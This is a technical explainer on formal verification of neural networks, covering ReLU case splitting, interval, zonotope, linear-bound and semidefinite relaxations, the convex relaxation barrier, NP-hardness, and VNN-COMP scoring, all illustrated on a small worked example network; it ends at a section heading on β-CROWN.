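# Tools for formally verifying neural networks: how they have multiplied and how far they scale

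## What is neural network verification, and why is it hard?

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set. A program that attempts this, called a verifier, takes a network and a property, which is a statement that every input in some set leads to an output in some allowed set. It tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, which is an input in the set whose output is not allowed. Demand for verifiers comes mainly from safety-critical uses such as aircraft control, and from the discovery in 2013 that a slight change to an image can make a network misclassify it.

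A trained neural network is a fixed function f, because training has already set its weights (its internal numbers). It turns one list of numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, into another, such as a score for each possible answer. Given a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs, verification means determining whether f(x) is in Y for every x in X. A single x in X with f(x) outside Y is enough to show that the answer is no.

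*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked properties of this form on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The lowest score marks the recommended advisory. In one property, X contains every situation in which the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Y requires the clear-of-conflict score to be at most 1,500.

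Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. It is defined for one input x₀, such as a photograph that the network classifies correctly, and a small number ε, the perturbation radius. X is the set of inputs that differ from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate, and Y is the set of outputs in which the correct class still has the highest score. The property is "local" because a proof covers only this small box around x₀, not photographs outside it.

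A test evaluates f at a single point of X, and X usually contains far too many points to test them all. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of robustness problems on small colour images with 3,072 input values and ε = 1/255, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. Even if each value can only stay the same or move one whole step up or down, the box contains up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

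Adversarial attacks work better than random sampling. They follow the network's gradient, the direction in which the score of the correct class falls fastest, and often find a counterexample within seconds. A counterexample settles the question without a proof, but one may still exist when an attack fails. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by training networks to misclassify points picked in advance while resisting attacks everywhere else. They then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could still find, which left 206 known counterexamples in 26 networks, all of which the attacks miss. These networks are artificial, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks contain such points, but it does show that a property can be false even when strong attacks find no counterexample.

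### A network small enough to check by hand

Networks are built from neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through an activation function. The most common activation function in verification work is the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU neuron is active in the first situation and inactive in the second. Consider a network with two inputs, two such neurons and one output:

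y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Let both inputs range between −1 and 1, and let the property be y ≤ 2.5. Once we fix each ReLU as active or inactive, y is a linear expression, so four cases cover all the inputs.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y becomes | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x₁ | 2 |
| positive | zero or negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| zero or negative | positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
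| zero or negative | zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum of y is 2, so the property holds with a margin of 0.5. The stricter property y ≤ 1.5 is false, and the input (1, 0), where y = 2, is a counterexample. The property y ≤ 1.9999 is also false, but only about one random input in 40,000 violates it, so a thousand random tests would find no violation about 97% of the time.

Working through every case is slow on a real network, so a verifier usually begins with something cheaper. The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each quantity through the network:

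- x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and so does x₁ − x₂.
- After the ReLUs, each term lies between 0 and 2.
- The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 4.

Four is a correct upper limit, but it is above 2.5, so it doesn't show whether the property holds. The calculation treats the two neurons as unrelated, but they can't both reach 2, because the first needs x₂ to be 1 and the second needs it to be −1. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates this with the same two sums, without the ReLUs. They add up to 2x₁, which stays between −2 and 2, while interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. The looseness also compounds from layer to layer. Tighter bounding methods lower the 4, and splitting the problem into cases recovers the exact answer but takes more computation.

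A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it would always reach a definite answer given unlimited time. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. It would prove y ≤ 4.5 immediately, but it can only return "unknown" for y ≤ 2.5. The four-case check is both sound and complete. A program that declared a property proved because a million tests found no violation would be unsound.

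Both terms are easy to read too much into. Soundness is a property of the method in theory, and as Zhou and colleagues point out, a bug in the code can break it. Completeness assumes unlimited time. If a complete verifier hits a time limit, its user learns no more than from an incomplete verifier that returns no answer.

### Why exact answers are expensive

In the example, both neurons are unstable, meaning the input to each is positive at some points in X and negative at others. A neuron whose input keeps the same sign throughout X needs no case split, because its ReLU is either the identity or zero. Each unstable neuron doubles the number of possible cases, so ten give 1,024. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and if all of them were unstable, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible cases.

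This explosion happens in practice with a naive verifier. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose logic solver treats each ReLU as an either-or statement and may call its linear-inequality routine once for every combination of active and inactive neurons. According to Katz and colleagues, specialised tools before 2017 had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

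The doubling rule overstates the count, because many combinations of states are geometrically impossible. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches state along a straight line in the plane, and 1,000 lines cut a plane into at most 500,501 pieces, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. More generally, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of linear pieces grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d). Ignoring constant factors, six hidden layers of 50 neurons with five inputs give around 10⁵¹ pieces, which is far fewer than the doubling rule's 10⁹⁰ but still too many to list.

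Listing the pieces is nevertheless close to the best possible general method. Froese and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, any algorithm that works on all networks needs time that grows like n raised to a power proportional to d. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that certain logic puzzles have no algorithm substantially faster than exponential. Verification is therefore much easier for networks with few inputs, but an image classifier has thousands.

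In the best-known hardness result, which is older, Katz and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the evidence is the counterexample itself. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe that none exists.

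The argument works by translating a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. The translation gives each variable one input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and builds the logic from arithmetic:

- "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "q₁ or q₂ or q₃" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if none is.
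- "All n clauses are true" becomes the requirement that the clause outputs add up to n.

An input that meets the requirement is a satisfying assignment, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly. This works only if the construction forces every input to be 0 or 1. Network inputs are real numbers, and if every input is ½, each clause adds up to 1½ and its output is 1, so every formula looks satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the piece Katz and colleagues added to force inputs to 0 or 1 allows every value between them. Katz's group repaired it in a later version. Sälzer and Lange's own repair requires ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) to equal ½, which, for inputs between 0 and 1, happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

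Sälzer and Lange also fixed a gap in the other half of the proof, the claim that the problem belongs to NP. Checking a counterexample is quick only if the counterexample is short, and the original argument set no limit on its length. They instead use the on-or-off state of each ReLU as the evidence. Fixing these states leaves a system of linear inequalities, which computers solve efficiently, and a short counterexample follows. The theorem therefore stands, even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and biases take just three values (one negative, one positive and zero). However, the problem can be solved efficiently if the number of ReLUs has a fixed cap.

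NP-completeness rules out a complete verifier that is fast on every network and every property, unless every problem in NP turns out to be easy. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but NP-completeness suggests that a proof that none exists may have to be very long. As Katz and colleagues pointed out, the theorem does not show that the networks people actually train are among the hard ones. Their verifier postponed splitting on a ReLU for as long as it could, and they found that it could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The ACAS Xu networks all have the same number of neurons, yet Ladner and colleagues note that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished.

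Verifiers can handle even some networks built from the hardness proof. The 2026 competition included 100 random 3-SAT formulas translated into ReLU networks, half of them satisfiable, with between 2 and 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all 100. Two others, NNV and n2v, found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas but settled none of the unsatisfiable ones, the same lopsidedness described above. This is modest evidence about hardness, since an ordinary 3-SAT solver easily solves random formulas with 100 variables. But it does show that the theorem alone isn't enough to determine which networks are within reach, so they have to be tested.

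### How the yearly competition keeps score

Most of the comparable measurements come from VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which has run every year since 2020. It tests tools on instances, each consisting of one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with a hundred photographs. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which are supposed to total no more than six hours, although two benchmarks in 2026 went well over. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. Those with fewer votes, but at least one, go into an extended track with its own ranking.

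The organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026 each team chose one of three machines. One had 64 processor cores and no graphics chip. The other two had fewer cores and one graphics chip each, and the larger chip had 24 gigabytes of memory. Tools get no bonus for speed as long as they answer within the time limit.

The result tables use the logic terms SAT and UNSAT, whose meanings are easy to reverse. Each property is stated in a file, in a format called VNN-LIB, that describes a counterexample. For the small network above, the file would specify x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 and y above 2.5. UNSAT, for "unsatisfiable", means that no such input exists, so the verifier has proved the property. SAT means that the verifier has found a counterexample.

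A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. One mistake cancels fifteen correct answers, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the tool reporting a violation must produce a counterexample that passes the organisers' check.

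They then rescale each benchmark so that the tool with the most points gets 100. On the 2026 ACAS Xu benchmark, which has 186 instances, three tools answered everything correctly and earned 1,860 points. The verifier nnenum gave 183 correct answers but incurred one penalty, so it earned 1,680 points and scored 90.3. NeuralSAT also gave 183 correct answers but had no penalty, and scored 98.4. Scores cannot fall below zero, so a very poor result on one benchmark does not reduce a tool's points from the others. Agate finished ACAS Xu with −6,050 points and received a score of 0.

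Because the scores are rescaled, they rank tools within one year but poorly measure how much the tools can do. A tool scores 100 when no other tool does better. On a 2026 benchmark of deliberately difficult image classifiers, the verifier α,β-CROWN scored 100 while solving 38 of 60 instances. Every benchmark also carries the same weight, so a set of 12 control problems counts as much in the final ranking as a set of 1,080 sentence-classification problems.

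## How do verifiers bound what a network can output?

Most of the tools in the competition prove a property by computing guaranteed limits on a network's outputs and checking that everything within those limits is allowed. Researchers call this bound propagation because the limits pass from one layer to the next. Weighted sums are easy to handle, but it is harder to bound unstable ReLUs, whose input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. A verifier encloses the bent ReLU curve in a relaxation, a simpler shape that contains every possible value and usually some impossible ones.

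A tighter shape gives better limits but usually takes more computation. The table compares the main methods on the small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true range of y is 0 to 2. The third column shows roughly how the computation grows for a fully connected network with L layers of n neurons and about n inputs.

| Method | What it stores | Growth in work | Range found for y |
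|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Two numbers per neuron | Ln² | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotopes | A centre and a list of directions | Up to L²n³ | −1 to 3 |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly, CROWN) | Two lines per neuron and a matrix of coefficients | L²n³ | 0 to 3 or −2 to 3, depending on the lower lines |
| Linear bounds with optimised slopes (α-CROWN) | The same, plus adjustable slopes | L²n³ for each optimisation step | 0 to 3 |
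| Star sets (approximate) | A centre, directions and a list of inequalities | Up to two linear programs per neuron | 0 to 3 |
| Linear programs | One variable per neuron, three inequalities per unstable neuron | Two linear programs per neuron | 0 to 3 |
| Semidefinite programs | A matrix with an entry for every pair of neurons | (Ln)³ | 0 to 2.41 |

### Intervals and zonotopes

Interval arithmetic finds the lower limit of a weighted sum by multiplying each positive weight by its input's lower limit and each negative weight by its input's upper limit, then adding the results. For the upper limit, it swaps the two input limits. A ReLU turns a lower limit l and an upper limit u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

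Because intervals ignore how neurons are related, the error can grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this by using intervals for some of the intermediate limits in a tighter method. This moved the output limits by up to 5.6 on a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 with six layers.

A zonotope keeps some of the relationships. It is defined by a centre c and directions g₁, g₂, …, and contains every point c + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … in which each e lies between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so the two ReLU inputs are e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂. Because both expressions use the same e₁ and e₂, their sum is exactly 2e₁, and weighted sums add no approximation error.

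An unstable ReLU does lose something. The zonotope rule encloses the curve in a sloping band and uses a new variable for the position within the band:

ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μe_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both ½. Adding the two neurons gives y = e₁ + 1 + ½e₃ + ½e₄, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is tighter than the interval result because e₂ cancels. The lower limit is looser because the band extends below zero, while a ReLU's output is never negative.

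Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, note that a zonotope gains one direction for each unstable neuron. In a deep network with many unstable neurons, the matrix representing the zonotope therefore grows wider from layer to layer. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition tools CORA and PyRAT rely on zonotopes.

### Linear bounds and the choice of slope

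Linear bounds enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve and is the lowest straight line that stays above it. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α is free. DeepPoly and CROWN, which come from different groups, both use these bounds. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that the two methods are mathematically identical. The zonotope rule is the special case in which both lines have the same slope.

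To find an upper limit for y, the verifier works backwards from the output:

1. It writes y as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs.
2. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. The result is a linear expression in that layer's inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The verifier repeats the replacement until only the network's inputs remain.
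4. It sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression largest.

In the example, each upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The x₂ terms cancel because the verifier writes the bound in terms of the inputs before taking any maximum.

The lines depend on l and u, so a verifier normally has to repeat this backward pass for the neurons of every hidden layer. This repetition accounts for the L² in the table. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do quickly.

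The lower limit depends on α. If both slopes are 0, then y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. If both are 1, then y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. For each neuron, DeepPoly and CROWN usually use l and u to choose whichever slope, 0 or 1, leaves the smaller area between the lines. Here l and u are equal in size, so both slopes leave the same area, even though choosing 1 gives a limit 2 below the true minimum.

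No fixed choice of slopes works for every property. For example, slopes of 1 prove that y ≥ 2x₁, while slopes of 0 prove only that y ≥ 2x₁ − 2. α-CROWN therefore uses gradient ascent to adjust each slope separately to suit the property. If both slopes in the example network start at the same value α, the lower limit on y itself is −2α, so gradient ascent on that limit pushes α towards 0. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any point and remain sound. The optimisation can also improve upper limits in deeper networks, where negative weights bring the lower lines into the calculation.

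SuperSimple, which a researcher at RWTH Aachen built as a baseline, runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the instance. It placed ninth of 13 tools in the 2026 competition.

### Star sets, linear programs and semidefinite programs

A star set resembles a zonotope, but its coefficients must satisfy a list of linear inequalities instead of each ranging freely between −1 and 1. The verifier can therefore apply ReLU exactly by cutting the star at z = 0, leaving the positive part unchanged and setting the neuron to zero in the other part. In the example, this produces four pieces and the exact range of 0 to 2. However, each unstable neuron can double the number of pieces, which is the explosion described in the previous section.

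The approximate rule keeps a single star. It introduces a variable r for the ReLU's output and adds three inequalities:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Three linear bounds enclose a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU curve between l and u, the lower and upper limits of its input. Finding the largest value in a star set means solving a linear program, which maximises a linear objective subject to linear inequalities. NNV, a tool that uses star sets, tries approximate rules before the exact one.

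Other verifiers write the triangle inequalities for the whole network as one linear program. This keeps both lower lines, r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, whereas a linear-bound method uses a single line, r ≥ αz. In principle, α-CROWN reaches the same optimum if l and u are fixed and its search finds the best slopes. It takes much less computation on large networks because it doesn't need a general-purpose solver.

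Semidefinite programs start from an exact description of a ReLU with input z and output r: r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r(r − z) = 0. The last condition contains products, which linear programs can't express. A semidefinite program replaces each product with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix that must be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues). Genuine products always satisfy this condition, so the relaxation is sound.

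The products carry information about how neurons vary together. Write s = r₁ + r₂ and d = r₁ − r₂ for the two ReLU outputs in the example. Adding the equations r₁² = r₁z₁ and r₂² = r₂z₂ gives

(s² + d²)/2 = x₁s + x₂d ≤ s + |d|

Therefore s²/2 − s ≤ |d| − d²/2 ≤ ½, so s is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The semidefinite program gives the same bound, which is well below 3 but above the true maximum of 2.

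Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SDP-CROWN* that the computation needed to solve semidefinite programs grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, and that these programs are impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons even with specialised solvers and graphics chips.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Five of the methods in the table give a bound of exactly 3. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explained why in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately, using only the limits l and u on that ReLU's own input, can give tighter bounds than the linear program built from triangles. This applies to zonotopes, linear bounds and "dual" methods, which solve a mirror-image version of the optimisation problem.

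In the example, when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLU inputs equal 1, so both true outputs are 1 and their sum is 2. The triangle for each ReLU allows its output to be as high as 1.5, and neither triangle prevents both outputs from being 1.5 at once, which gives a sum of 3.

To see how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the best possible linear programs for a range of image classifiers, on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. One network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons, with training against attacks, and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. At ε = 0.1 the results were:

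- An attack made the network misclassify 15.9% of the test images.
- An exact solver with an hour per image placed the true figure between 16.3% and 34.4%.
- The best linear program could guarantee only that the figure was at most 61.6%.
- A much cheaper method of the same family guaranteed 71.3%.

At least 27 percentage points of the gap between the linear program's bound and the true figure therefore came from the relaxation itself, and years of computation improved the bound by less than 10 points over the faster method. This is good evidence that refining the same kind of relaxation has limited value for such networks. The limit matters less when training has already made the relaxation tight. For a network of the same shape that Salman and colleagues trained this way, the linear program gave an upper bound of 17.2% at the same ε, and the true figure was 14.5%.

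### Relaxing several neurons together

The barrier applies only to methods that relax neurons one at a time, so one remedy is to relax several at once. Each ReLU input in the example can range from −2 to 2, but together they always satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, so they lie in a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The sum of the two ReLUs is convex, so its maximum over the diamond is at a corner. Its values at the corners are 2, 2, 0 and 0. A joint relaxation can therefore include the inequality r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2, which gives the exact answer.

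Verifiers can also get past the barrier without grouping neurons. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a tighter relaxation that handles one neuron at a time but relates its output to the separate inputs of its weighted sum. In the example, x₁ is never more than 1, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. The two bounds add up to 2. The limit of 3 comes from reducing everything known about a neuron's inputs to l and u, and a method that keeps more of this information can give a lower limit.

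Joint relaxations have so many possible inequalities that computing them for every neuron is slow. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) computed them for only a few neurons, chosen by rules that verifiers already use to decide where to split a problem into cases. Adding this technique to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49% more local robustness problems on MNIST networks and cut total running time by 17%. The comparison covers only fully connected networks and other bounding methods within Marabou, so it doesn't show how the technique would perform in a faster verifier.

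Theorists have since worked out what each relaxation can express. Baader and colleagues asked which functions have at least one ReLU network whose computed range is exact for every input box. The answers for functions made of straight pieces were:

- With one input, intervals can handle every function that only rises or only falls, but not every convex function.
- With one input, linear bounds and triangles can handle every convex function as well.
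- With one input, joint relaxations can handle every such function, using a network with a single hidden layer.
- With two or more inputs, triangles fail even for max(x₁, x₂), however large or cleverly designed the network is.

In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) bound the function x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1. Its true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. A relaxation that also relates the ReLU's output to x₂ gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, so the upper bound is exactly 1.

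Their main result, however, is that joint relaxations remain incomplete even if they capture every neuron in a layer perfectly. The proof uses a network whose first layer can output the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). Any convex shape that contains the first two points must also contain the third. If the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, where u₁ and u₂ are the first layer's outputs, the true minimum is 1. But the relaxation includes the impossible point (1, 1), so it gives a lower bound of 0 or less. Multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes the error arbitrarily large.

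Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem either. If a method relaxes only a fixed fraction of the layers together, inserting layers that copy their input unchanged can move the troublesome parts too far apart for the method to cover them at once. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier and formalised the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

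They also found an advantage for joint relaxations. Every continuous function made of straight pieces can be represented by a network for which a joint relaxation gives the exact range. Their construction isn't a practical verification method, because it builds the exact range into the network, so the range must already be known. For an arbitrary network, exact answers still require splitting the problem into cases, although tighter relaxations can reduce the number of cases.

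### Bounds for Euclidean perturbations

Local robustness properties usually cover a box of inputs. Some instead cover a ball, allowing any change whose Euclidean length is at most ρ, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others.

Linear bounds work poorly when the input region is a ball, because verifiers derive the lines for the smallest box around it. With n inputs, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, they are 28 times as far.

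SDP-CROWN corrects this by using semidefinite programming to recalculate the constant term for the ball, while keeping the slopes that α-CROWN produces. For example, when ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is bounded over a disc of radius 1 centred at zero, the lines for the surrounding box add up to (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, which reaches 1.71 on the disc. SDP-CROWN lowers the constant from 1 to 0.71, so the upper bound drops to 1.41, the true maximum. It needs only one extra adjustable number per layer, whereas a semidefinite program needs about n². Chiu and colleagues proved that the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n, but only for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, so the evidence for real networks is experimental.

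The largest network used to test SDP-CROWN had about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, and classified the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. On 200 images with ρ = 8/255, SDP-CROWN proved that the network was correct and robust on 63.5%, taking 73 seconds per image. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 72.5%. α-CROWN proved this for 2.5% of the images, and BICCOS, which adds case splitting and extra inequalities to linear bounds, for 6%. A full semidefinite program could not run on a network of this size. On a small MNIST network, it verified 53% of images, compared with 32.5% for SDP-CROWN, but took about 18 minutes per image instead of 2.5 seconds.

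These gains depend heavily on Chiu and colleagues having retrained all the networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. A very simple method also does well on such networks. It multiplies the maximum stretching factors of all the layers to bound how much the output can change, then checks whether that change could alter the classification. This proved robustness for 47.5% of the images on the largest network, far more than α-CROWN or BICCOS. The retraining also lowers accuracy. One of the MNIST networks reaches 87.5%, while a network with identical layers and ordinary training reaches 98.5%.

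The same group later addressed networks without this special training. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced SDP-CROWN's weakness to how it handles the tilted ellipsoid produced when a weight matrix stretches and rotates the ball. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in another whose axes line up with the coordinates, which is much too large if the tilted ellipsoid is long and thin.

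The new method keeps the tilted shape by storing the matrix that produced it. Using this shape exactly would again require a large semidefinite condition, so the method uses a stricter test that is easier to compute. The test bounds the relevant matrix by summing the absolute values of the entries in each row. In convolutional layers, which connect each neuron only to a small patch of the image, most of these entries are zero. The method also optimises the slopes for the new shape, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN.

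The table gives the percentage of 200 images on which each method proved the network correct and robust. The Lipschitz column gives the product of the layers' stretching factors, which is an upper bound on the network's true Lipschitz constant. Only the first two of the seven networks had the special training.

| Network | Lipschitz limit | Ceiling from attacks | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with case splitting |
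|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 1.1 | 84.5 | 0 | 17 | 81.5 | 84 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 5.1 | 72.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| MNIST CNN-small, ordinary training | 1,132 | 98 | 3 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 |
| MNIST CNN-small, trained against attacks | 514 | 98.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small, ordinary training | 325 | 75.5 | 5 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
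| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 632 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4 | 446 | 53 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 |

On the five networks without special training, the new bounds alone beat the best earlier method by 17 to 57.5 percentage points. The simple stretching-factor method proved nothing on any of them. The new bounds were slower than SDP-CROWN on CIFAR-10, taking 20 to 25 seconds per image instead of 7 to 8.

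However, these five networks are much smaller than the 65,000-neuron one, with roughly 4,800 to 6,200 ReLUs each, judging by their layer sizes. The experiments also applied the tilted shape only to the first layer, where it is exact, so they don't show how much accuracy it would preserve deeper in a network.

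## How do verifiers search for a definite answer?

Most tools work through three steps, in order of increasing computation. They first attack the network to look for a counterexample, then bound its outputs. If the attack finds no counterexample and the bounds are too loose to prove the property, a counterexample may still exist, so the tools split the problem into cases and bound each case separately.

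The attack comes first because it can end the search within seconds if the property is false. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) describes two attacks that the verifier NeuralSAT runs before anything else. One samples inputs and improves on the best of them without gradients, and the other follows the gradient. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV begins by simulating a fixed number of inputs, while Agate runs its attack and proof search at the same time.

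How often a verifier needs the third step, case splitting, depends heavily on the network. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran α,β-CROWN with its standard settings on six sets of image-classification problems. It solved 617 instances, and 411 of these were proofs that required case splitting. The share ranged from 32% for a CIFAR-10 network to 90% for a network trained on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs.

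### Early exact methods

Reluplex, the 2017 verifier from Katz's group, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It treats the input z and output r of each ReLU as separate variables and looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints, temporarily allowing r to differ from ReLU(z). It then corrects these mismatches one ReLU at a time. If it has to correct the same ReLU too often, it splits on that ReLU.

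The earlier sections used the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. For example, to look for a counterexample to y ≤ 2.5, the solver might start by setting both ReLU outputs to 1.3, which makes y = 2.6. Repairing the first ReLU requires x₁ + x₂ = 1.3, which is possible. Repairing the second also requires x₁ − x₂ = 1.3, so x₁ would have to be 1.3, which is outside the allowed range. Other starting values fail in similar ways, and by splitting on the ReLUs the solver eventually proves that no values work.

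Another exact method turns the network into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU, with limits l and u on its input, gets one binary variable a and four inequalities:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ ua, r ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces r = z, and setting a = 0 forces r = 0, so the encoding is exact. A general-purpose solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the triangle relaxation from the previous section. For example, setting both binary variables to 0.75 allows the impossible outputs of 1.5 described there. The solver then splits on the binary variables until they are all 0 or 1.

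Mixed-integer programs work well when there are few unstable neurons. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) solved them for 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that running times grew almost exponentially with the number of binary variables. Some programs took milliseconds, while many with fewer than 200 binary variables hit the 2,500-second time limit. α,β-CROWN still uses this encoding on smaller networks, with limits l and u that it has already tightened by bound propagation.

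### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers now use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one, but only splits further where the bound is too loose. On the example, with the property y ≤ 2.5, it works as follows:

1. Over the whole box, linear bounds give y ≤ 3, which settles nothing. The verifier splits on the first ReLU.
2. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs zero, so y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. This is at most 2, so the case is settled.
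3. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x₁ + x₂, so y ≤ (3x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. This still reaches 3, so the verifier splits on the second ReLU.
4. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 as well, then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
5. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 instead, then y = 2x₁, which is also at most 2.

The verifier proves the property with three final cases, while checking every combination would take four. The difference is small because this example has only two neurons. With 100 unstable neurons, settling a case after ten splits avoids checking up to 2⁹⁰ combinations.

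The method is complete because a case becomes a linear problem once every ReLU's state is fixed, and solving that problem either proves the property for the case or gives a counterexample.

### How β-CROWN uses the splits

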